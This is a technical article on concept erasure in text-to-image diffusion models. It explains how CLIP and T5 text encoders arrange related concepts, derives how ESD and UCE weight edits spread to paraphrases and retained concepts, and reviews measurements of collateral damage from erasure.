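# Erased concepts and their semantic neighborhoods in the text encoders of image generators

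## How a prompt becomes an image, and what it means to erase a concept

Text-to-image systems generate pictures from written prompts. Concept erasure means changing such a system after training so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, such as an artist's style, a kind of object or a category of explicit picture. Researchers have worked on it since about 2023, mostly on Stable Diffusion, a family of image models whose weights anyone can download. Developers train these models on huge collections of pictures from the web, so the models can reproduce material the developers would rather keep out. Filtering the collection and retraining is expensive, and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it noticeably hurt the performance of Stable Diffusion 2. A filter on finished images is cheap, but people who run the model on their own machines can switch it off. If it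 works, editing the model avoids the problems of both methods.

Whether erasing a concept works depends on how the system splits its work between two networks. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the generator uses those vectors to turn noise into an image. Most erasure methods edit the generator and leave the encoder unchanged. The encoder therefore still produces vectors for "dog", "puppy" and "an animal that fetches sticks", and an edit that stops the generator from drawing a dog for one of these prompts may not stop it for the others.

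### From words to pixels

When someone types "a photo of a dog" into Stable Diffusion 1.4, a tokenizer splits the prompt into units called tokens from a fixed vocabulary (here one per word), adds start and end markers, and pads the list to 77 positions. The text encoder turns these into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Each vector depends on its own token and the ones before it, so "dog" gets a different vector after "hot" than after "a photo of a". The generator receives the whole sequence of vectors. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model, calls this the "non-pooled" output, meaning that the vectors aren't first combined into one.

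The encoder here is the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and training pulled each caption's vector toward the vector of its own image and away from those of other images. The text half learned which captions go with which images, but not how to generate an image.

Drawing happens in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrink a picture and restore it. In Stable Diffusion 1.x this turns a 512 by 512 color image, 786,432 numbers, into a 64 by 64 grid with four channels, 16,384 numbers. Captions play no part in that stage. The generator then learns by repairing damage: training adds noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed image, and the generator must predict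 the noise from the damaged version $z_t$, the step $t$ and the caption's embedding $c$. The loss is the average squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2 .$$

CompVis trained the first version for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION, a public collection of web images with their captions, and then for another 194,000 steps on 170 million of the collection's larger images. Almost everything the system can draw of a dog, including its coat, its legs and the ways it sits, comes from this training.

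To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and passes the result to the autoencoder's decoder. It usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the rule for combining them, known as classifier-free guidance:

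$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)], \qquad \alpha > 1 .$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and the scale $\alpha$ amplifies it. Some erasure methods use the same difference to set the direction in which they steer the generator.

The prompt enters through cross-attention. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), a method for making Stable Diffusion follow prompts more closely, locates these layers at four resolutions of the generator, on grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells wide. Each layer computes

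$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c,$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the features of the half-finished image and $d$ for the length of a key. Every location in the image supplies a query, and every token supplies a key and a value. The better a token's key matches a location's query, the more of that token's value the location receives. Keys therefore settle where "dog" has influence, and values settle what it contributes there. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) has maps of these weights for each word of a prompt, including "bear" and "bird" at successive steps of one image.

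In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the only weights in the generator that act directly on the text embedding. If the embeddings of two prompts differ along a direction that all of these matrices map to zero, that difference cannot affect the image.

### Shared and frozen encoders

Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder and generator together, under one loss. Stable Diffusion instead used a ready-made CLIP encoder and kept it frozen throughout training, an idea that CompVis credits to the paper on Imagen, Google's image model. This gives developers an encoder that has already learned from far more data than they may have themselves. *JUICE* (2026), a research model for both text and images, keeps its encoders fixed partly for that reason, and its default text encoder still belongs to the T5 family, a group of Google language models that learned from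 text alone.

The text encoder is also "shared" in the literal sense that many systems load the same public file. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* package stores the text encoder in a separate folder from the generator. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed edition of a recent Alibaba model, contains only the generator, so users must add a public encoder. The parameter counts in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which announces an open-weight generator with 5.6 billion parameters, also exclude text encoders.

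Kim and Qi count this modularity as a strength of methods that edit CLIP, since one edited encoder can serve every generator built on CLIP. But it also means that replacing the edited encoder with the public original undoes any erasure that exists only in the encoder. That is a good reason to ask how much editing the generator alone can achieve.

Image generators have changed text encoders several times. Stable Diffusion 2 switched to OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. Stable Diffusion XL added a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). Fan and colleagues list three for Stable Diffusion 3, including T5. T5 also supplies the sequence of text vectors in DeepFloyd IF and FLUX.1.

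Since 2025, several developers have switched to language models that also take images as input for their text encoders. Qwen-Image pairs a 20-billion-parameter generator with Qwen2.5-VL (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025), and its successor uses a frozen Qwen3-VL (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a generator coupled to a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. FLUX 3 Image Klein uses a small Qwen3-VL, according to NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

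| System | Year | Text encoder | What the encoder learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | images with captions |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | images with captions |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | images with captions |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2023 | T5-XXL | text |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 and T5-XXL | both kinds |
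| FLUX.1 | 2024 | T5-XXL, plus a summary vector from CLIP ViT-L/14 | both kinds |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL | text and images |
| FLUX.2 | 2025 | Mistral-3 24B | text and images |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 and 2.1 | 2026 | Qwen3-VL | text and images |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 2026 | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | text and images |

The older line of text encoders is still competitive in quality. In *i1* (2026), a fully open recipe for training image models, two sizes of Qwen3-VL did worse as text encoders than T5Gemma, a newer relative of T5. Placing an instruction before the prompt raised the smaller Qwen3-VL's score on a prompt-following test from 82.29 to 82.82, still below T5Gemma's.

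For erasure, how the newer systems process text vectors matters more than which encoder they use. Most erasure research was developed on Stable Diffusion 1.x, where a fixed text embedding passes through a known set of key and value matrices. Qwen-Image-2.0 joins text and image vectors into one sequence and runs both through the same attention layers, and Klein also combines its text and image streams in joint attention. The text vectors then change from block to block inside the generator, so an edit designed for the old matrices has no exact counterpart. Fan and colleagues report that older erasure methods often fail to carry over to Flux.

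Qwen-Image-2.0 also has a "prompt enhancer", a language model that rewrites a short request into a detailed one before the encoder receives it. "A photo of a dog" may become a paragraph about coat, posture and lighting, so the encoder would seldom receive the short phrase that an erasure was fitted to.

The first Qwen-Image learned from billions of image-text pairs. Some captions came from websites and included real names, such as those of plants or cartoon characters. A captioning model wrote others and, according to the technical report, could not identify every character. Presumably, then, training paired some pictures of a named character with text that described the character without the name. If so, the generator learned a paraphrase route (a prompt that omits the target's name but still leads the system to draw it) directly from training, and the route is not an accident of the encoder.

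### Three meanings of "erased"

Kim and Qi define erasure by a condition on the output: given a prompt that includes the target concept, the system should not return an image typical of that concept. This is a modest requirement, but the same survey describes one method as "ensuring erased concepts remain irrecoverable", which is a much stronger claim. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, similarly shift between suppressing a concept when a prompt invokes it and removing it from what the model is able to generate. "Erasure" therefore covers at least three claims, which need different evidence.

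Name removal means that prompts containing "dog", such as "a dog on a beach", no longer produce dogs. Because every image starts from random noise, the claim is best stated as how often these prompts still produce dogs over many images, compared with the rate for the unedited system.

Prompt removal covers every prompt a person might ordinarily write to get a dog. A single paraphrase can refute it, for example if "a puppy asleep in a basket" reliably produces a dog. No finite list of prompts can establish it, so a good score applies only to the prompts tested. A dog may also appear in response to "a family picnic", which doesn't ask for one. That counts as a failure if the aim was to keep dogs out of pictures, but probably not if the aim was to stop people from requesting them.

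Generator removal is the claim that no input can make the generator produce a dog. The inputs include strings of characters nobody would type, vectors that no prompt produces, and a noisy photograph of a dog for the generator to clean up. A dog produced from any of these can refute the claim. However, a powerful enough numerical search over inputs might construct the picture itself, and would then succeed even on a generator that was never trained on images of dogs. Running the same search on such a generator is the obvious control.

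Generator removal implies prompt removal, which in turn implies name removal, but the reverse implications don't hold. An ordinary prompt that produces a picture of a puppy therefore disproves both generator removal and prompt removal, while an artificial vector that produces one disproves only generator removal. None of the three is machine unlearning, which Xie and colleagues treat as separate. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, regardless of what the model can still draw.

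### Near in meaning, near in vectors

The prompts that threaten prompt removal belong to the target's semantic neighborhood, the words and descriptions that people would take to mean a dog or something close to one. "Hound" is in it, and so is "the animal that chases the mail carrier". The embedding neighborhood is a different set: the vectors that lie close to the vector for "dog" under some stated distance. Researchers commonly use cosine similarity,

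$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length.

For whole prompts, the similarity score depends on how the vectors are compared. Each prompt yields a sequence of vectors, and researchers can compare the final ones, the averages, or the sequences position by position. "A photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" share four of their five words and may score as near neighbors partly for that reason, while a good description of a dog that shares no words with the first prompt may score as distant. Fan and colleagues had a similar problem with T5. They found standard similarity measures less effective there for identifying concepts unrelated to the target, and attributed this to T5 embedding whole sentences, whereas CLIP gives usable vectors for words.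 They had a language model choose the unrelated concepts instead.

The distance between two prompts in the encoder's space is only indirect evidence of how different their images will be, because the generator processes the embeddings through its own weights, which can shrink a large gap or magnify a small one. After a concept such as "dog" is erased, the frozen encoder still produces many different vectors for it. Which meaning of "erased" applies depends on whether the generator still draws a dog when it receives one of those vectors.

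### Two families of method

Most methods that edit the generator fall into two families. In both, the editor picks an anchor, a harmless concept or empty prompt whose output will replace the output for the target concept. The anchor for "dog" might be "animal", and Kim and Qi give the example of replacing "Van Gogh" with "artist".

One family of erasure methods trains the generator's output toward the anchor. If the erased concept is "dog" and the anchor is "animal", an untouched copy of the generator predicts the noise for "animal". A second copy receives the embedding of "dog" and is trained, through many small corrections, to match the first copy's prediction. Some of these methods update only the cross-attention layers, while others update much more of the network.

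The other family rewrites the cross-attention matrices in a single calculation, without a training loop. It solves for new key and value matrices that treat the embedding of "dog" as the old ones treated "animal", usually with extra terms that hold retained concepts in place. This is much faster, and it changes only how the generator takes in text. The weights that shape fur and legs stay as they were. (Other methods alter the encoder, or step in only while the system is making an image.)

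Xie and colleagues point out that both families assume concepts are at least partly separable inside the model. Both also start from a list of prompts that the editor supplies, often little more than the concept's name. If "puppy" and "hound" are not on that list, the encoder returns the same vectors for them as before, and any change in how the edited generator uses those vectors is a side effect of fitting it to "dog".

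## How far a weight edit spreads from the name it was fitted to

An edit fitted to "dog" also changes what the generator produces for "puppy". For one family of methods, a short formula gives the size of that change, which depends on both the target and the list of retained concepts. Adding a neighbor of the target to that list can mean that the edit has almost no effect on a paraphrase of the target.

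ESD and UCE, both from 2023, represent the two families. ESD trains the generator's output, and UCE rewrites its matrices. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both as baselines, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD.

### Training the output away from the target

ESD stands for Erased Stable Diffusion. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train one copy of the generator against a frozen copy of itself. Both receive the same half-finished image $z_t$. The frozen copy, with weights $\theta^*$, predicts the noise twice, once for the target's name $c$ and once for the empty prompt $\varnothing$. The trained copy, with weights $\theta$, receives only $c$, and its loss is

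$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]\Big)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The equation subtracts the difference in square brackets, which classifier-free guidance normally amplifies. With $\eta = 0$, the trained copy would learn to treat "dog" as an empty prompt. With $\eta = 1$, the usual setting, it learns a prediction for "dog" that is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the original was, but in the opposite direction. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs no pictures of dogs, because the trained copy generates the half-finished images used in training.

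Only $c$ appears in this loss, so the effect on "puppy", which the editor wants to erase, and "cat", which the editor wants to keep, depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed some of his style from images prompted with other painters' names. The researchers recommend ESD-u for concepts that should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention them, because the layers outside cross-attention produced the features of a car whether or not the prompt contained the word "car".

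In ESD-x, the gradient of any loss with respect to a key or value matrix $W$ has the form $\delta c^{\top}$, where $c$ is the input text vector and $\delta$ is the error signal from the layers above. A step along this gradient changes the matrix's output for another vector $p$ by $c^{\top}p / c^{\top}c$ times as much as its output for $c$, so the more the vector for "puppy" overlaps with the vector for "dog", the more of the change it receives. This estimate is approximate because a prompt supplies many vectors and ESD uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

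ESD-u's spillover is larger and follows no such simple rule. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase ten object classes one at a time and had an image classifier label 500 new pictures per class. On average, erasure cut the share of pictures recognized as the erased class from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" lowered accuracy on the other classes to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly failed. The model dropped crosses but still drew the buildings, and the classifier recognized a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%.

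### Rewriting the matrices in one step

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training loop with a least-squares problem. For every key and value matrix $W$, UCE finds a new matrix $W'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{c}\lVert W'c - Wa\rVert^2 + \sum_{r}\lVert W'r - Wr\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W' - W\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum makes each target $c$ produce what its anchor $a$ used to produce. The second keeps the output for each retained concept $r$ the same. The last term penalizes any change. It is included partly because the solution requires inverting a matrix, and without this term the matrix has no inverse when there are fewer listed concepts than embedding dimensions (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.x). *Empty SPACE* (2026), which presents a more recent method of the same kind, notes that the term also helps preservation in general.

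With a single target, the solution is short enough to derive here. Write $D = W' - W$ for the change to the matrix, and collect the two protective terms in

$$K = \sum_r rr^{\top} + \lambda I .$$

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\big(Dc - W(a-c)\big)c^{\top} + DK = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D\,(K + cc^{\top}) = W(a-c)\,c^{\top}.$$

The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix plus an outer product, then yields

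$$D = \frac{W(a-c)\,c^{\top}K^{-1}}{1 + c^{\top}K^{-1}c} .$$

Multiplying by the vector $p$ of some other prompt gives the side effect:

$$Dp = g(p)\,W(a-c), \qquad g(p) = \frac{c^{\top}K^{-1}p}{1 + c^{\top}K^{-1}c} .$$

The edit pushes every text vector in the same direction, $W(a-c)$, which is the full replacement of "dog" by "animal". Vectors differ only in the share $g$ of this change that they receive, and the target's own share is always a little below 1. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves the related result that the edit moves a retained concept's vector by at least a certain fraction of the distance it moves the target. With one target, that fraction is $g(r)/g(c)$.

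Even a full share of the edit may not be enough to erase a paraphrase. The vector for "puppy" is $p = c + d$, where $d$ is the difference between "puppy" and "dog". If $g(p) = 1$, the new matrix treats $p$ as the old one treated $a + d$, which is "animal" plus that difference. $d$ may still carry enough information about dogs for the generator to draw one.

The formula also shows what kind of edit UCE is. One can write the new matrix as

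$$W' = W\Big(I + \frac{(a-c)\,c^{\top}K^{-1}}{1 + c^{\top}K^{-1}c}\Big),$$

and the factor in brackets doesn't contain $W$. It is the same for every key and value matrix in the generator. Since text enters Stable Diffusion 1.x only through these matrices, the edited generator produces exactly the images that the original would produce if someone placed one fixed linear map between it and the encoder. The same holds for many targets at once. For a single target, the map is also reversible unless $g(c) - g(a)$ happens to equal 1, so some vector still comes out of it as "dog". UCE therefore cannot achieve generator removal. Whether it achieves prompt removal depends on whether ordinary prompts come near such vectors.

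### A worked example with invented vectors

Suppose an embedding has only three dimensions, and let $c = (1, 0, 0)$ stand for "dog", $r = (0.7, 0.714, 0)$ for "wolf" and $p = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529)$ for "husky". A fourth vector, $q = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, stands for "poodle". All four have length 1. The numbers are invented, and the words only make them easier to follow. Let $\lambda = 0.1$. (This isn't comparable with the 0.5 that *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses for UCE, because $\lambda$ matters only relative to the squared length of the vectors, and CLIP's token vectors don't have length 1.)

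If no concepts are retained, $K^{-1}$ is 10 times the identity, and each vector's share of the replacement is its overlap with "dog" times 10/11. The husky receives 0.55 of the replacement and the wolf receives 0.64, even though the editor did not intend to change the wolf.

Suppose the editor notices that images of wolves are damaged and adds "wolf" to the retained list. This lowers $c^{\top}K^{-1}c$ from 10 to 5.55 and $c^{\top}K^{-1}p$ much further, from 6 to 0.60.

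| Vector | Overlap with "dog" | Share, nothing retained | Share, "wolf" retained | Share, "wolf" protected exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" ($c$) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "wolf" ($r$) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "husky" ($p$) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| "poodle" ($q$) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

The edit still works on "dog" and barely affects "wolf". But the share of the edit that reaches "husky" has dropped from 0.55 to 0.09, although nobody put "husky" on any list. Protecting "wolf" has therefore made it possible again to get around the edit by writing "husky" instead of "dog".

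The poodle went the other way, and its share rose above 1. For vectors of length 1, a single retained concept and a small $\lambda$, the share is roughly proportional to

$$c^{\top}p - (c^{\top}r)(r^{\top}p),$$

which is the paraphrase's overlap with the target minus the part that runs through the retained concept. For the husky this is 0.600 − 0.594, so nearly everything it has in common with "dog" it also has in common with "wolf". For the poodle it is 0.80 − 0.09. Protection therefore doesn't weaken an edit evenly. It shelters paraphrases on the retained concept's side of the target and exposes those on the far side.

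How often real prompts fall into the husky's position depends on the encoder, but a retained concept can be closer to the target than a paraphrase is. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) found in *CRCE* that CLIP places "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "guide dog". Protection also appears to spread to unlisted concepts. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase ten artists while retaining lists of different lengths, then checked the results on 100 artists who were on neither list. With at least 500 retained artists, those 100 styles hardly changed. This helps editors, who can't list every painter. But the algebra treats an unlisted description of an erased painter the same way as an unlisted painter, so retaining the same 500 names would protect both from the edit.

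### Protecting retained concepts exactly

In the example, the wolf still received 0.10 of the edit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to this leftover in *SPEED*, arguing that UCE always does some damage to retained concepts and that the damage builds up as the number of targets grows. Their proof that the damage can never be zero seems too strong, because $g(r)$ is exactly zero when there is one target and one retained concept at right angles to it. But text vectors from the same encoder are seldom exactly at right angles, so the objection still holds in practice.

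SPEED allows only changes that leave every retained vector exactly where it was. It does this with a projection matrix $P$, which removes from a vector everything that lies in the space spanned by the retained concepts. In the notation used above, and leaving out SPEED's further refinements, the share becomes

$$g(p) = \frac{c^{\top}Pp}{\lambda + c^{\top}Pc} .$$

Since $Pr = 0$, every retained concept has a share of zero. What remains of the target is $Pc$, the part of "dog" that no combination of retained concepts can reproduce, and the edit reaches a paraphrase only as far as the paraphrase shares that part. In the example, the husky's share falls to 0.01. (SPEED itself sets the penalty's weight to 1. The last column of the table keeps it at 0.1 so that the columns are comparable.)

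Exact protection also limits the edit, because each independent retained vector removes one dimension from the space in which the edit may act. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 768 such vectors would make any edit impossible. Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list of retained concepts. They compute how far an unprotected edit would move each one, which for a single target is proportional to the square of its share $g$, and drop those that move less than average. Then they add slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts to cover more of the space around them. When they erased Van Gogh, dropping concepts in this way reduced the average disturbance to four other painters from 48.17 to 38.02 on FID, a distance between two sets of images. However, the method seems poorly suited to erasing paraphrases of the target, because it keeps and widens protection around the concepts that overlap most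 with the target, which are the most likely to shield a paraphrase such as "husky" from the edit.

SPEED preserved retained concepts much better than UCE when Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once and ran a face-recognition model on the generated images. After UCE, it recognized none of the erased celebrities but only 20.92% of the retained ones, compared with 89.66% for the original image generator. After SPEED, it recognized 5.87% of the erased celebrities and 85.54% of the retained ones. The test prompts were templates built around each celebrity's name, so these figures are evidence that the names were removed, but they don't show what a description of the person would produce.

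### Where the algebra stops

The formula treats a prompt as one vector, while Stable Diffusion 1.x receives 77. When a concept's name has several tokens, UCE fits the edit to the last one, but the new matrices then act on every position of every prompt and change each by a different amount. In "a photo of a dog", the end marker and the padding also carry information about the dog, so the model might still draw a dog using positions that the edit barely changes. The edit also protects retained concepts only approximately, because the vector for "cat" in "a cat on a windowsill" differs from the one on the retained list.

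*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. But in newer generators with joint attention, the formula describes at most the first block that receives the text vectors. Closed-form edits can still work there, and Zhang and colleagues report successful erasures on FLUX.

The bigger gap is between the share of an edit that takes effect and how much the picture changes, because the matrices are followed by the softmax, the rest of the network and dozens of denoising steps, none of them linear. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related experiment in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They blended the embedding of "English springer", a breed of spaniel, with that of a second concept in varying proportions and gave the blend to an unedited Stable Diffusion.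 A UCE edit blends its target $c$ with $a$ in the same way, since $W'c = W[(1-g)c + ga]$ with $g = g(c)$. With "church", "French horn" or "garbage truck" as the second concept, the picture changed gradually. With "Border collie" it switched abruptly between 40% and 50%, and with "golf ball" between 40% and 70%. An edit with $g = 0.5$ may therefore leave the dog intact or remove it completely, depending on the pair of concepts. The share $g$ can suggest which prompts an edit is likely to miss, but it can't predict the pictures.

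### Which concepts suffer when one is erased

UCE's original test on objects provides little evidence about spread because its classes, such as fish, parachute and French horn, are not closely related. Gandikota and colleagues erased the same ten classes as in the ESD test, one at a time and with no retained concepts. Recognition of the erased class fell to 2.6% on average, while accuracy on the other nine was 79.8%, slightly above the original 78.2%. With nothing retained, the formula predicts damage in proportion to overlap, so testing that prediction requires concepts that are close together.

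Bui and colleagues built such a test, NetFive. It has 25 concepts from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main concept and four relatives. To find the relatives of "English springer", for example, they generated 500 pictures of it and counted how often an image classifier placed each other label among its ten best guesses. "Clumber spaniel" appeared for 315 of the 500 pictures, and "Border collie" for 39.

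They then erased one concept at a time, using the empty prompt as the anchor, and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 concepts. They measured damage as the drop in the share of pictures for which the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions. The drops for every pair of erased and tested concepts form a map of impact.

After Bui and colleagues erased "English springer", the classifier found no springers. The edit clearly degraded images of the four related dogs but left nearly everything outside the group unharmed. Other rows of the map show a similar pattern, which the researchers call locality. Erasing "Van Gogh" or "Taylor Swift" also had little effect on the 25 objects. These results are broadly what one would expect if an edit spreads by overlap, and the pattern also held for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder.

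The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model already drew both poorly. The classifier's top five guesses included the right label for only about 60 to 80% of their pictures, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". Plausibly, every erasure disturbs all concepts slightly, but the effect shows only in those the model already drew poorly. The stricter measures support this. Bui and colleagues used them to detect weak effects on distant concepts, and when only the classifier's first guess counted, "oboe" lost more than 30 points after every erasure.

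The map is also asymmetric, since erasing A can hurt B more than erasing B hurts A. Overlap alone doesn't explain this, because $g$ is the same in both directions when nothing is retained and the vectors have equal length. The difference must come from something else, such as the vectors' lengths, each concept's distance from the anchor, or how strongly the generator represented each concept before the edit.

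Bui and colleagues work mainly with output training, so their map doesn't test the UCE formula itself. They also chose related concepts by classifying pictures, without measuring distances between embeddings. The map shows that damage stays among concepts that look alike, but these may not be the concepts that the text encoder places close together.

Erasing several concepts at once does far more harm. When Bui and colleagues used UCE to remove five of the ten object classes at once, all five disappeared, but the classifier's top-1 accuracy on pictures of the other five fell from 78.0% to 23.4%. Gandikota and colleagues had erased all ten classes together and found almost no loss on general captions. Differences in $\lambda$, anchors or retained lists might explain this disagreement, but the number of targets can't.

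### The choice of anchor

The size of the edit also depends on the anchor, through the factor $W(a-c)$. Bui and colleagues compared seven anchors for the main concept in each group: a synonym, two related concepts, a general term such as "dog" for "English springer", two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The synonym damaged other concepts least but also erased the target least, because replacing $c$ with $a$ changes little when the generator draws the same thing for both. Unrelated anchors performed about as well as the empty prompt. Among the anchors that did erase the target, close relatives that aren't synonyms, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", preserved other concepts best. General terms still harmed the target's relatives.

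A later experiment in the same paper shows that erasure can weaken when the anchor is too similar to the target. Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches a list of candidates for a good anchor during training. When the list was ImageNet's class names, the erased objects were absent from the classifier's top five guesses in 93.48% of pictures. The figure was 41.84% with a list ChatGPT had written of things resembling each target. For "church", the search on that list settled on anchors such as "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine".

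A close anchor protects other concepts because it makes the replacement small, but this can also make removal less effective for paraphrased prompts. In the formula, a paraphrase moves by its share of $W(a-c)$. If the anchor for "English springer" is "Clumber spaniel", the edit moves the springer's name only a short distance to change the breed in the picture. A description of a springer that receives half the edit moves half that distance and may still produce a springer.

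## Measurements of how CLIP and T5 arrange related concepts

An edit fitted to "dog" changes "puppy" only to the extent that their vectors overlap, so its effect on paraphrases depends partly on how the text encoder arranges their vectors. In CLIP, distance from "dog" is a poor test of whether a term refers to a dog, and a word's meaning also spreads into the vectors at later positions in the prompt. Researchers have made far fewer such measurements on T5 and on the language models that newer systems use as text encoders.

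### What each training task rewards

CLIP's training compares whole captions with whole images. In a batch of $N$ images and their captions, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. Half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a scale that training also adjusts. The other half compares each caption with all the images in the same way. The loss falls when each image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch.

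Synonyms therefore end up close together if they accompany similar pictures, even when they share no letters. A subtype may not end up close to its broader category. Pictures of guide dogs, for example, tend to include a harness and a person, which pull the caption's vector away from that of a plain "dog". Cats and dogs, by contrast, both appear on sofas and in gardens. The loss pushes their captions apart, but separating them further brings less benefit once the right caption scores clearly higher than the wrong one.

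Word order matters even less. Training requires different vectors for "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" only when one batch contains both scenes, which must be rare. An encoder that treated captions as unordered sets of words would do almost as well.

The text vector in this loss is the one at the end marker. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) point out that CLIP's training optimizes only this vector, while Stable Diffusion passes all 77 text vectors to the generator. The layers that compute the end-marker vector produce the other 76 as by-products.

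*Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) contrasts T5's text-only training with CLIP's. T5 was trained mainly to restore missing stretches of text. Words that fit the same gaps get similar vectors, so "dog" and "cat" should again be neighbors, because people take both to the vet. A dog's appearance affects the vector for "dog" only if people write about it. Word order matters much more than in CLIP, since the gaps in "the dog chased the ..." and "the ... chased the dog" are filled by different words. T5 also lets each position draw on the whole sentence, whereas a position in CLIP can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

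T5's training task doesn't compare sentence vectors or require a single vector to summarize a sentence, which may be why Fan and colleagues found standard similarity measures less useful on T5. Neither CLIP's task nor T5's trains the encoder to put every kind of dog inside one boundary and every cat outside it.

### Distances from "dog"

Xue and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between CLIP's vector for "dog" and the vectors of 15 phrases for dogs and 15 for other animals. The vectors have length 1, so the distance is $d = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity.

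| Distance from "dog" | Phrases for dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.419 | family dog, pet dog, pooch | none |
| 0.419 | puppy | cat |
| 0.42 to 0.50 | house dog, domestic dog, working dog, dog breed, canine companion, show dog | pig (0.466) |
| 0.50 to 0.57 | guard dog, service dog (0.533), mongrel, guide dog (0.539), hound (0.570) | wolf, fox, dingo, goat |
| above 0.57 | none | monkey, sheep, domestic cat, coyote, ferret, jackal, hyena, raccoon dog, dhole |

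No sphere around the vector for "dog" contains all the subtypes of dog and excludes cats. A sphere large enough to include "hound" also includes "cat", "pig", "wolf", "fox", "dingo" and "goat". Shrinking it enough to exclude "cat" leaves only three of the 15 phrases for dogs inside. Xue and colleagues cite these figures as evidence against an erasure method that samples random points around the target's vector and treats them as synonyms.

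Distance still helps to distinguish dog phrases from other animals. The dog phrase is closer in about 85% of the table's 225 possible pairs of one dog phrase and one other animal. Most of the exceptions involve "cat" and "pig", so choosing what to erase by distance would especially harm those two concepts.

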